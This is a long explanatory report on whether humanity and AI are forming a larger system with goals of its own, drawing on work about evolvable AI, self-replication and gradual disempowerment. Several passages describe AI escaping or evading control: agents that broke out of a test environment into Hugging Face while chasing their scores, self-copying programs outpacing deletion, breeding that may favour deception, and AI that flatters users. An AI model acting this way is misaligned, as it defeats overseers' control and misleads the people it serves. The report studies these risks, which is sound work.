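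He also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story about an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. To choose every step by its effect on paperclips, the AI would have to compare far too many possibilities. Even a 500-word answer from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10,000^500 = 10^2000 forms. Language models avoid this search by considering only continuations that are plausible given what humans have written, and human values are built into that plausibility. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would therefore not consider feeding people into it.

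Heylighen expects people and AI to complement each other in the global brain. AI can process more text than anyone can read, but people have bodies and learn from experiments and trial and error. People and AI should work together better the more closely their values match.

He makes one exception, for AI agents that could copy themselves. If the copies varied, selection would favour those that spread most, whether or not they were useful to anyone. Such agents might compete with people for electricity. He compares them to an intelligent, adaptive computer virus and advises against giving AI agents the ability to replicate.

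The argument about impossible searches is weaker than it looks, because a system can pursue a narrow goal very well without pursuing it perfectly. Another of Heylighen's examples is chess, which he says has about 4 × 10^88 possible sequences of moves. Chess programs, whose only goal is to win, examine a tiny fraction of these sequences and still beat every human.

The argument about usefulness depends on who uses AI, and many of its largest customers are companies and governments. An AI that faithfully adopts a company's goals makes the company better at pursuing them, including any that leave out its staff. AI could therefore strengthen a larger system that disregards the interests of its parts, even if AI never has goals of its own.

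The 2026 paper is also in tension with *The Global Superorganism*, which describes world society as autopoietic. World society does produce its own components, since it trains its workers and builds the machines that make other machines. If self-production gives a system values of its own, world society might have them even though the AI inside it does not. Heylighen could reply that self-production becomes a drive only with natural selection, which a planet does not seem to undergo.

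### One planet and no rivals

Animals have goals because their ancestors left more descendants than competitors that behaved differently. But the Earth is the only inhabited planet we know of, and it has no offspring, so selection between planets can't have given it a goal.

The biologists Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins raised this objection in the early 1980s against James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which says that living things help keep the Earth fit for life. Dawkins pointed out that natural selection could explain such regulation only if there were many dead planets where it had failed. Hoel feared a global mind's goals because of the same lack of selection, while Doolittle and Dawkins took it as a reason to doubt that the planet had evolved to regulate itself.

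Natural selection isn't the only possible source of goals, though.

A system can have a target without having evolved, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees. People can design worldwide systems with targets too. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every UN member has joined, countries have cut production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by about 99 per cent.

**Learning.** Levin's cat-recognising network got its target from training, without having to compete with other networks. Parts of the world economy also adjust to results, as when a firm drops a product that loses money or a website shows more of whatever keeps people watching. A planet-wide system that learned in this way would steer towards whatever counted as success. Profits and viewing time are much easier to record than whether someone's life is going well.

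Doolittle later argued that selection can work through survival alone, because something that lasts has more time to acquire features that help it last longer. To illustrate, suppose the world economy can have one of two arrangements, a fragile one that lasts 5 years on average and a durable one that lasts 50. If each is equally likely to follow a collapse, the world would spend 50/55, or about 91 per cent, of its time under the durable arrangement. An arrangement may last because people like it or because they can't get rid of it.

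**Competition within the planet.** In 1983, Lovelock and Andrew Watson described Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where black and white daisies grow best at 22.5°C. Black daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while white daisies reflect sunlight and cool theirs. When the sun is faint, black daisies grow faster because each one warms its own patch. As they spread, the whole planet warms. As the sun gets brighter, white daisies take over and cool the planet. Over a wide range of sunlight, the temperature stays near the one that suits daisies, although no daisy aims for it and the planet doesn't compete with other planets.

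Daisies as a whole benefit in Daisyworld because the heat that helps a black daisy grow also warms a planet that is too cold for daisies. But in a real economy, a factory that burns cheap coal can outgrow a cleaner rival, while everyone on Earth shares the warming it causes. If such factories keep outgrowing cleaner ones, the planet will move steadily towards a state that almost none of its inhabitants would choose.

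The single-planet objection is a strong argument against the idea that the Earth has evolved to want its own survival. It doesn't refute premise 5, because competition among firms and states could steer a planet without any selection between planets. A goal that arose this way would probably be cruder than an animal's, because natural selection wouldn't have corrected it over many generations.

### Is human society becoming an organism?

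Some biologists think humans may be going through an evolutionary transition in individuality, as cells once did. But a planet-wide system wouldn't have to be a new individual in the biological sense.

Carmel compares human societies with bodies and insect colonies by size, specialisation and whether members can survive and reproduce apart. In the biological transitions he had studied earlier, size increased enormously and specialisation increased with it. Members lost the ability to live apart early on, and this seemed to drive the process. Human society shows a similar pattern. Its largest political unit has grown from hundreds of people to over a billion in 12,000 years, and the number of occupations has risen from between two and four to more than 5,000 in a current American list. He therefore proposes, as a hypothesis to be tested, that human society is undergoing such a transition.

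His method makes growth look smoother than it was. He records only the largest society of each period and ignores declines, so the curve for size can never fall. World population growth would also have made the largest states bigger, even if people had become no more closely integrated. More importantly, his measures show how far people depend on a society, which supports the claim that people can no longer live apart. They don't show whether the society has a goal, and premise 5 also requires something that steers.

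Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, doubts that societies can become individuals. A beehive produces new beehives that resemble it, but human societies don't reproduce this way. One society may expand and displace another, as grey squirrels have displaced red squirrels in parts of Britain, but he sees this as replacement, not reproduction. He thinks a partnership between each person and an AI device is much more likely to become a new individual.

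### How a person and a device could evolve together

Rainey's proposal relies on what he calls ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings make a group reproduce before it can do so by itself. His laboratory demonstrated this with two strains of bacteria that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The researchers put a mixture of both in each of 60 wells. Every 48 hours they chose the 30 wells closest to an equal mix and moved two samples from each into fresh wells. This made the pairs of strains reproduce as units, which the bacteria could not do by themselves. Both strains survived under this selection, but when the researchers chose wells at random, the green cells, which grow slightly faster, had taken over completely after 35 rounds.

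A law could do something similar for humans and AI:

1. The law requires everyone to have an AI device, whose algorithms adapt to its owner.
2. Some combinations of person and device lead to more surviving children than others, for example because the device affects health or the choice of a partner.
3. When a child receives a device, the contents of a parent's device go onto it.
4. Combinations of person and device now vary, reproduce and resemble those of the previous generation, so natural selection can act on the combination.
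5. Selection favours combinations whose members work closely together. They come to depend on each other, and eventually the law is no longer needed.

Parents already pass phones, applications and subscriptions on to their children. Rainey worries that a state or religious group could interfere with this transfer and bias the next generation's behaviour towards its own aims.

He calls the copying a relatively trivial matter, but selection on such combinations would be slow. Suppose half of all families have devices that lead them to raise 2.2 children instead of 2. If every child inherits the parents' version intact, these families will make up about 72 per cent of the population after ten generations, or more than 250 years. AI companies, meanwhile, replace their models within months and can send the same update to millions of families at once. Each update would erase many of the inherited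 differences that selection needs. To keep the process going, the law would have to protect each family's version from updates for centuries. (The figures are this reference's own.)

Rainey and Michael Hochberg took the idea further in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025). They compared it to the merger in which one partner became mitochondria and the other gave rise to the nucleus that now directs the cell. They argued that evolutionary theory doesn't guarantee that the partner that starts a merger will end up in charge. Humans made AI, but they could become like mitochondria in the new individual, indispensable but subordinate.

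#### A tool that becomes a part

Most known transitions in individuality joined lineages that had lived separately. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes transitions in which the new component comes from inside a lineage. AI would fit this description because it began as a human product. People see a product as a tool under their control, so they may not notice when either it or they become part of a larger individual.

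Rainey distinguishes three routes. AI systems might persist without reproducing and change the conditions under which people live. They might reproduce as independent lineages and form partnerships with humans, or children might inherit them, as in the earlier proposal. AI that merely persists does not produce a new evolutionary individual, because nothing copies the combination of humans and AI. That combination could still be a whole under premise 5, which doesn't require reproduction.

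His example of a business suggests a faster process than inheritance in families. Firms compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. If a firm stored its routines, knowledge, staff training and decision rules in an AI system, its owners could copy the system to another town, recruit new people and have a second firm much like the first. Competition would then favour firms that copy themselves reliably, and these would tend to hire and keep staff who comply with the AI's decisions. If each firm produced a copy every two years, a single firm would become about 1,000 in 20 years, less than a human generation.

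Franchise chains already copy their routines into new branches through manuals and training courses. Their staff haven't become anything like mitochondria, because they can resign and spend their evenings as they please. Copying firms would therefore absorb people much further only if it also weakened their outside options or their ability to object.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, PNAS published *Evolvable AI* by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, one of the two biologists who wrote the standard account of evolutionary transitions. The paper concerns the kind of AI for which Heylighen makes his exception. Müller and colleagues distinguish a "breeder" setting, in which people decide which AI systems to copy, from an "ecosystem" setting, in which systems reproduce without human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find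 the distinction useful but say regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when a system has become too capable of evolving.

Breeding AI may be riskier than breeding cattle. Farmers have controlled cattle for thousands of years, but they never needed cattle to be better at outwitting people. Breeders of AI will select for intelligence, which may help the systems deceive people and escape, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, which summarises the paper. Imperfect control also selects for whatever evades it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. An AI system wouldn't need to be cleverer than humans to be dangerous, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

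Suppose a rogue program makes 20 copies of itself in each round and defenders delete 99 per cent of them. On average 0.2 copies survive, so the program soon dies out. If defenders catch only 90 per cent of the copies of a new variant, an average of two survive and the variant's numbers double every round. Müller and colleagues call for absolute and complete human control over reproduction. In this example, defenders could succeed with less than complete control, but a fairly small improvement in the program's ability to hide would defeat them.

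#### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 and continued the discussion in an essay. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that people have fully domesticated today's AI. A gene has interests, in his sense, because its effects determine how many copies of it there will be. Once a language model is in use, its future doesn't depend in this way on whether it deceives anyone. He argues that a model that seems deceptive is reproducing a human pattern, as is a chatbot that declares its love without having romantic feelings. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, similarly finds that imitation of human behaviour better explains reports that AI systems try to preserve themselves.

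Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders of complex AI can only test how it behaves, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry points out that dog breeders also selected for visible traits for thousands of years without understanding the genetics. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into vulnerable computers. They accept that evolution did not produce these abilities but argue that they could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

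The two sides agree on more than the exchange suggests. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) had already granted that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. They disagree mainly about how close the danger is. The copying experiments show that AI systems can copy themselves, but evolution also requires the copies to survive outside the laboratory, differ in ways that their own copies inherit, and compete over many rounds.

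AI can also do serious damage without any evolved interest of its own. One reader of Boudry's essay saw "functional self-preservation" in a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the incident, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. That fits Boudry's view that AI has no drive to survive. It fits Heylighen's view less well, because nobody had asked the agents to attack the platform. Training had made them good at getting high scores, which isn't the same as giving people what they want.

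### Absorption and replacement

Szathmáry warns that evolvable AI could "replace or at least dominate humans". Replacement is a different danger from the one Levin described. When grey squirrels spread through Britain, they competed with red squirrels and carried a disease that killed them, but they didn't make them parts of a larger system. The bacteria that became mitochondria are still inside the cells that absorbed them. Self-replicating programs that took electricity from people would be more like the grey squirrels, while a worldwide network of firms that people could neither leave nor influence would be more like the cell.

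Replacement by a rival and absorption into a larger whole are different dangers, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other. A program that copies itself onto a thousand computers isn't evidence that people are becoming parts of a whole, and a population that can't live without the world economy may face no rival. The two dangers also call for different defences. People need control over copying to stop a rival from multiplying. To avoid harmful absorption, they need ways to leave a whole or change what it does, which deleting rogue programs wouldn't provide. A whole could still turn from absorbing people to replacing them if it no longer needed its human parts.

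### Could a part find out?

Levin suspects that something like Gödel's theorem prevents a part from understanding the goals of its whole. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system with mechanically checkable rules and enough arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. But the theorem concerns formal proof, and people learn most things from evidence. They can also discover that something has a target without understanding the reason for it. A visitor who opens a window and hears the heating come on can infer that something is regulating the temperature without knowing why the owner likes 20 degrees. The node in Levin's cat-recognising network is in a similar position to the visitor.

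Carmel and colleagues ask how anyone could assess guesses about a higher level that may not exist or may only be starting to emerge. People have an advantage over cells because they can collect records from the entire planet. According to BP's annual statistics, world energy use fell by about 4 per cent in 2020, during pandemic restrictions, and by 2021 it was above its 2019 level. Haff's technosphere should recover in this way, but so should billions of people who each want to travel, heat their homes and go back to work. More recoveries of this kind therefore wouldn't show which explanation is right.

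The informative cases are those where most people want the system to change course. People managed this with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they have had much less success with carbon dioxide. Yearly emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since countries signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992. Conflicting interests could explain this even if the system isn't resisting its members, because many people want both lower emissions and cheap energy, and each country gains if the others make the cuts. The ozone chemicals also had affordable replacements and were a small part of the economy. People can redirect some worldwide systems, but it is much harder when the whole economy relies on what they want to change.

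The causal test that Jørgensen and colleagues use could provide better evidence. Researchers could build one model that treats the world economy as a single agent seeking energy, and another that includes only the aims of people, firms and states. They would then use both to predict, in advance, the effects of a new tax, a war or a cheaper source of power. If the single-agent model repeatedly predicted these effects as well as the other model did, with far fewer assumptions, it would be reasonable to say the economy had a goal of its own.

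Advance predictions matter because people see agents too readily. A common explanation, which Heylighen mentions, is that our ancestors lost little by mistaking the wind for an enemy but could die from the opposite mistake. A feeling that some larger power is directing events is therefore weak evidence that one exists. Lacking that feeling is also weak evidence against one, if Hoel is right that the members of a group mind would take its thoughts for their own.

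Individuals can look for smaller signs that they are part of a system with its own goals. Suppose an office rewards its staff for completing a form that no manager, owner, customer or regulator wants. If the form comes back every time somebody abolishes it, the office may be pursuing a goal that none of the people involved shares. The staff would have to find out who asks for the form, since an outside insurer may simply require it without their knowing.

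Whether people are becoming part of a larger mind is a separate question, because an evolutionary individual need not think as a single system, as Shi (2026) points out in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. Shi describes five levels of connection between people and AI. At the lowest, AI is a tool that its user can put away without changing any habits. At the highest, a person and an AI would jointly maintain memories of events, each would change what the other remembers, and the shared memories would affect planning, feelings and conversation. Shi considers this level unproven. A navigation app can become indispensable while remaining far below it. A driver who switched the app off for a month would learn how much she depended on it, but not whether she was part of a system with a goal.

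## Whether being needed protects the parts

Drivers who depend on a navigation app can take some comfort that the company behind it also depends on them, since it would close if they all stopped using it. Economies and states need people too, which is the usual reason for believing that they can't treat people very badly without harming themselves. Premise 6 is that whatever has protected people so far can lapse.

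### What a system has to provide

Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, proposed two rules for how humans and the technosphere depend on each other. Under the rule of performance, most humans must do work that the technosphere needs. Under the rule of provision, the technosphere must give most humans an environment in which they can survive and function, since people who are starving or ill can't run power stations. Both rules apply only to "most humans", so a system could satisfy them and still ruin a large minority.

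In a 2018 blog post, *3.5 The Rule of Provision*, Haff explains the rule with the examples of a student and a shirt button. A university offers its students an education and better prospects, and they attend classes, pay fees and sit exams. A shirt holds its button in place with strong thread and a buttonhole of the right size. If the student stops taking exams, the university may expel him, and if the button cracks and falls off, it ends up in the bin. Haff concludes that a system can be expected to stop providing for a part that no longer performs.

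In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) worries that change may become too fast for people to keep up. He thinks the technosphere would then lose its coherence and could no longer sustain human well-being. He suggests a compromise where people support the technosphere's growing use of energy and more of that energy goes to things like medicine. Both the warning and the compromise assume that the technosphere needs people.

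This report uses a small model of its own to show how much being needed protects a part. The whole gives the part t units of treatment, such as food, rest and safety, and each unit uses up one unit of the whole's output. The part produces 4√t units of output, so better treatment makes it more productive, but each added unit of treatment raises output by less than the one before.

| Treatment (t) | Output (4√t) | Left for the whole |
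|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 9.8 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 12 | 3 |

An indifferent whole chooses t = 4 because that leaves it with the most. A part that needs t = 6 for a good life doesn't get it. The whole gains from curing an illness that keeps the part from working, but not from relieving a pain that the part can work through.

Now suppose a machine can produce the same 8 units at a cost of c, leaving the whole with 8 − c. This exceeds 4 once c falls below 4. If the whole has only this one job to fill, it then switches to the machine and t drops to 0, even though the part works as well as ever. The part can't keep its place by accepting a lower t. If the machine costs 3.5, the whole keeps 4.5, and the part can't leave it more than 4 at any level of treatment.

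A part that had bargained for more than t = 4 would start to lose earlier. Under Nash's bargaining formula, a part that would get nothing by leaving receives 50 of 100 units. If a machine would let the whole produce 60 units without the part, the part's share falls to 20. So the machine can lower the part's share even if the whole never buys it.

### What happened to working horses

The horse is the best-known example of a part that lost its job to a machine, but an earlier machine, the railway, did not make horses unnecessary. Between 1840 and 1900, while railways took over long-distance transport, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew about sixfold. Trains brought more goods and passengers to the stations, and horses took them the rest of the way.

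Cars, lorries and tractors could also do the horses' remaining work. The United States had around 26 million horses and mules shortly before 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Feeding them had been expensive, since around a quarter of American cropland grew their feed at the peak. The economic historian Gregory Clark pointed out that there was always a wage at which every horse in England could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for the horse's feed.

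Much of the decline happened because farmers bred fewer foals, though many horses also went to slaughter. This was a disaster for horses as a kind, but its effect on their welfare is less clear, because a nineteenth-century streetcar company typically wore a horse out within a few years. The United States now has between six and seven million horses, mostly for riding and sport, and many of them probably live better than their working ancestors. People now keep horses largely because they like them rather than because they need them, but they keep far fewer.

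People, unlike horses, can own property, vote and explain what they want, so the comparison supports only a limited conclusion. Past usefulness, even through earlier waves of new machines, doesn't guarantee that the next machine will leave any work to do.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed argument that something similar could happen to people. It starts by observing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present. People make them do so partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting. But these institutions also need human work and thought to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this matters more. This need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

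In the economy, people are both the workers and the customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and labour has received about 60 per cent of output for over a century. A shop sells coffee to people who can pay, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, people can no longer earn that money through wages. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to faster rivals. Young people have less reason to train for work that AI may soon do, and employers have less reason to train them, so human skills decline even before AI has fully replaced workers.

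Culture has depended on people to carry it. A recipe or custom that helps a community tends to spread with that community. A harmful ideology can spread too, but it usually disappears if it destroys its believers. This limit weakens if AI systems can write, share and respond to ideas by themselves. An early example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from those posts, and some models from other companies could then easily adopt the same character.

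Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite research that links public schooling and wider political rights to the state's need for educated workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers to follow orders, and they may refuse. In Leipzig in 1989, for example, commanders held back from using force against protesters. A government with AI-run companies to tax and AI-run security forces would need far less from its citizens and could more easily prevent a revolt.

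These systems may not correct one another. If people lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But people would then depend on the state for their livelihood, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax and to persuade the public that handing more decisions to AI is sensible. All this can happen without any AI system seeking power, as long as managers, ministers and customers keep choosing what works best for them at the time.

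Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, and that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to this. For example, people who depend on a water company have not lost control of it if they can still vote to replace its managers.

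*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people may find the cultural loss hardest to notice, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. A worker knows when she has lost her job, but someone whose tastes and loyalties have slowly come to suit the systems around him may feel that he has changed his mind, and so see no reason to complain or vote against the change. The argument is plausible but hard to test, since people who change their minds for good reasons feel much the same.

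### Production that no longer serves anyone

A whole could gradually stop serving the interests of its human parts even if nobody in it behaved badly. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that tends to continue no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep walking and she catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

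Critch's main example is the "production web", an imagined future that develops roughly as follows:

1. Companies buy software that can do managers' jobs. Those that don't buy it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they make deals faster. Together, those in materials, construction, utilities and robotics come to need nothing from companies outside the web.
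3. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers are being harmed.
4. Regulators can't keep track of what the companies are doing. In one version, countries with strict rules lose business to countries with lax ones and then relax their own.
5. People eventually realise that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, but by then they depend on them for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

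In another version, software replaces engineers before managers, with the same outcome. Critch says competitive pressure works like a control loop, because it keeps rewarding faster production whichever company provides it. Such a process fits Flint's definition of an optimising system, though Critch prefers not to call it an agent. The larger system would therefore have a direction, but there would be nobody inside it who could be persuaded to change it.

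Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, doubted the story. He asked why companies whose AI served the shareholders would end up producing nothing for them. A company can invest and trade as efficiently as its rivals and still let its owners decide how to spend the proceeds. If oxygen ran short, a loyal AI would work as hard to secure it as to secure electricity.

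Critch answered that the directors would have told their automated chief executive to act faster than they could follow, because rival companies had done the same. It would obey them and make many trade-offs they wished were unnecessary. He sees this as companies failing to agree to slow down. He accepts that keeping people alive would take very few resources in the long run, but he expects companies that ignore human needs to gain a decisive lead early.

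How quickly companies that ignore people could take over depends on how much they save by doing so. Suppose, for illustration, that these companies start with 1 per cent of all capital and that their capital grows by 10 per cent a year, while all other capital grows by 9 per cent. They would need about 500 years to own half of everything. If other capital grew by only 5 per cent, they would need about 100 years. The takeover Critch describes therefore requires either a large advantage or very fast growth, and he doesn't estimate how large the advantage would be.

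### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their money from sources other than their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that a state cares less about its people when it needs them less.

Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and several other differences. He suggested three reasons. Citizens who pay little tax and receive generous benefits have less reason to demand a say in government. Oil money also pays for police and soldiers. And a country can grow rich from oil without the education and skilled jobs that have given workers influence elsewhere.

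Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected that countries with and without oil differ in other ways. Saudi Arabia might well be a monarchy today even if nobody had found oil there. They followed countries over time, in many cases from long before those countries had any oil. In general, countries did not become less democratic as their income from oil and minerals rose.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) then reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder democracy, but only from about the end of the 1970s. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit until many governments nationalised their oil industries. This fits the substitution model well, because oil can replace taxpayers only once the government receives the money. But Andersen and Ross proposed the break between the two periods after others had studied the data, so it is weaker evidence than a successful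 prediction would be.

Even if oil hinders democracy, it doesn't determine how well people live. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and education. Equatorial Guinea had one of the highest average incomes in Africa around 2010, but roughly one child in ten died before age five. Norway, which began finding large oil fields in 1969, remained a democracy and saves much of the oil revenue in a public fund. It already had elections, independent courts and a tax system when the money arrived.

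The Norwegian example suggests that people should secure their position before the state stops needing them. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing the use of AI, similarly argues that governments should pass such a tax before they lose the incentive to do so.

The comparison with oil may understate what AI could do. Oil replaces tax revenue, but a government still needs people to staff the ministries, guard the palace and drive the ambulances. AI might provide the revenue and also do much of that work.

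### AI and employment so far

Employment data do not yet suggest that AI is a cheap substitute for most workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are useful and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they found that chatbots had almost no effect on either, and could rule out average effects of more than a few per cent.

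Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) studied payroll records covering millions of workers in the United States. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to the least exposed jobs. Employment among older workers in the same jobs had not fallen similarly.

Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen systematically since late 2022 among workers in the jobs where people use AI most. They found weak evidence that employers were hiring fewer young people into these jobs. Anthropic sells AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but independent researchers had found much the same pattern.

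AI has therefore not displaced workers on a large scale in the periods these studies cover. The decline among young workers may have other causes, such as the rise in interest rates in 2022 and heavy hiring by technology companies during the pandemic. If AI is the cause, one would expect it to affect young workers first. A trainee often costs an employer more than she produces in her first months, so even a mediocre substitute can be cheaper.

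Steady employment figures are less reassuring about the future. They show that the machine is still too expensive or too limited for most jobs, but not how close it is to replacing workers. In the substitution model, the part is treated at t = 4 whether the machine costs 40 or 4.1, and loses everything when the cost drops to 3.9. In a simple simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, wages even rise for a while, because AI makes people more productive at the tasks it can't yet do, and then collapse before it can do all of them.

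People could also keep their jobs but lose influence over the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. Those teams may win if they are faster, even if their work reflects human values less well. An editor who approves 200 AI-written articles a day still has a job, but she decides much less about what people read than an editor who commissions five.

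### Reasons to expect that people will keep control

#### People own the machines

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, accepts in his critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people may stop earning wages. But he argues that machines don't own themselves, so the income they produce would go to the humans who own capital, and those humans could have AI invest it for them. If some AI systems did earn money of their own, governments could tax it and pay it out to people. He therefore expects economic power to become concentrated among fewer humans, while humans as a whole stay in control.

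Kulveit replied that owners can lose their position when an economy changes quickly. The paper cites Beren Millidge's example of English landowners, who entered the industrial revolution rich and powerful but lost ground to entrepreneurs. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. Davidson answered that this is equally true today, but a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while someone who lives entirely on investments may have nothing left.

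Owners can also lose control while keeping their title. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, and Kulveit notes that the King once had a large say in how to spend them. The comparison isn't perfect, since English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which people would have noticed.

Ownership makes it less likely that all humans lose control, because a few of them would have the means and motive to prevent it. It protects everyone else much less. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5 per cent of the country's wealth, so most of its members would live on whatever the owners or the government chose to give them. Even if a few people directed the larger system, it could still have no need for the others who are part of it.

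#### AI serves its users

Heylighen expects AI to stay useful to people because people select it for usefulness. If everyone had a loyal and very capable AI adviser, it could warn them that they were losing influence and negotiate for them. Ryan Greenblatt, who has argued along these lines, finds it hard to believe that shareholders and ministers would never ask such an adviser whether a planned change would take away their power, or would ignore the answer.

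A defender of the paper replied by describing a contest between two teams of people and AI, in which only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to gain as much power as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The first team wins, but its people may no longer be in charge of it. Greenblatt asked in reply why only one team should survive. Companies and countries often fall behind rivals without disappearing, and rivals can make agreements.

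In *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, an online discussion of the paper, one of Kulveit's co-authors says that even perfectly loyal personal AIs might not solve such problems. He asks whether people would find it easier or harder to cooperate if they all became cleverer together. In an arms race, AI diplomats might find a treaty that human diplomats had missed. But they might also find cleverer ways to commit their side to a threat, which could make a treaty harder to reach.

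Kulveit doubts that most AI will be loyal to individuals. He expects a ministry's AI to serve the ministry and a company's AI to serve the company. He also thinks that ministers and chief executives already serve their institutions more than they direct them. If he is right, loyal AI would strengthen the institutions that people need to restrain.

Davidson guesses that if developers learn to make AI do what people want, the loss of control by all humans is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want. The reasoning behind this guess is sound, because a handful of leaders with honest advisers should find it easier to cooperate than billions of people do. He also describes a scenario that he finds more convincing than he had expected. In it, people can still buy honest AI, but more and more of them prefer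 AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over more decisions.

Loyal AI makes the bad outcome less likely if it is loyal to individuals and they listen to it. If companies and governments own most of it, it may make that outcome more likely.

#### There will always be something left for people to do

The principle of comparative advantage gives economists a good reason to doubt that machines can make human work worthless. Even if AI is better at everything, it can't spend the same hour on two tasks, so people can still earn money from the tasks where AI's lead is smallest. The economist Noah Smith used this principle in 2024 to argue that well-paid jobs could remain plentiful.

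Suppose an hour of machine time earns £500 in drug research, and the same machine could do five hours of a cleaner's work in an hour. An owner who used it for cleaning would give up £500 to save five hours of human work, so a human cleaner can charge up to £100 an hour. But if companies build so many machines that an hour of machine time earns only £5, the cleaner can charge no more than £1 an hour.

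Comparative advantage holds in both cases, since the cleaner still has work, but she can't live on £1 an hour. She is like Clark's horses, whose wage would not have paid for their feed. Comparative advantage protects people as long as machine time is scarce, which could last for decades if chips and electricity remain expensive. But if companies can keep building more machines, it only delays the fall in wages to a level people can't live on. Jobs where customers insist on a human, such as priest or nanny, may last longer, though these workers need customers who still have an income.

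#### Pensioners

Rich countries spend a lot on people who no longer work. In the United States, 35 per cent of people over 65 were poor in 1959, compared with around 10 per cent in recent decades, and larger public pensions account for much of the improvement. A system indifferent to its parts, like the one in the substitution model, would have cut these people off when they retired. This spending is evidence that modern states give some weight to people's interests even when they don't need those people's work, or that voters can make states act as if they did.

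Pensioners have advantages that a whole population without work would lack. Most worked and paid taxes for decades. Their children still work, and nearly every worker hopes to retire, so pensioners have allies the state needs. Even so, they are among the first to suffer when a state fails. Prices in Russia rose about 26-fold in 1992, which wiped out the savings of millions of people too old to rebuild them.

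This comparison gives some reason for hope, because caring for the part takes a smaller share of a larger output. If machines raise the whole's output from 8 units to 800, the whole can keep treating the part at t = 4 for half a per cent of what it produces. It would need very little concern for the part to do so if it values each extra unit less the more it has, but an indifferent whole would still save the half per cent. The example of pensioners is evidence against the bad outcome while ordinary people can still vote governments out, but much weaker evidence after that.

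#### People will fight back

In the gradual disempowerment scenario, people lose power over many years and never effectively resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this lack of resistance is the scenario's main weakness. He objects that the many feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, whereas in real societies people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and change course. He quotes a historian who compares a new technology to an open door, which people can decide not to walk through.

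Jedlička also expects people to act before the technology arrives, because they respond to what they believe is coming. A rumour that a bank is failing can bring it down even if its finances are sound. Fear of AI could likewise lead to strikes, bans or violent conflict years before AI could replace most workers. If Jedlička is right, people are less likely to slide quietly into powerlessness, but the conflict might itself do great harm.

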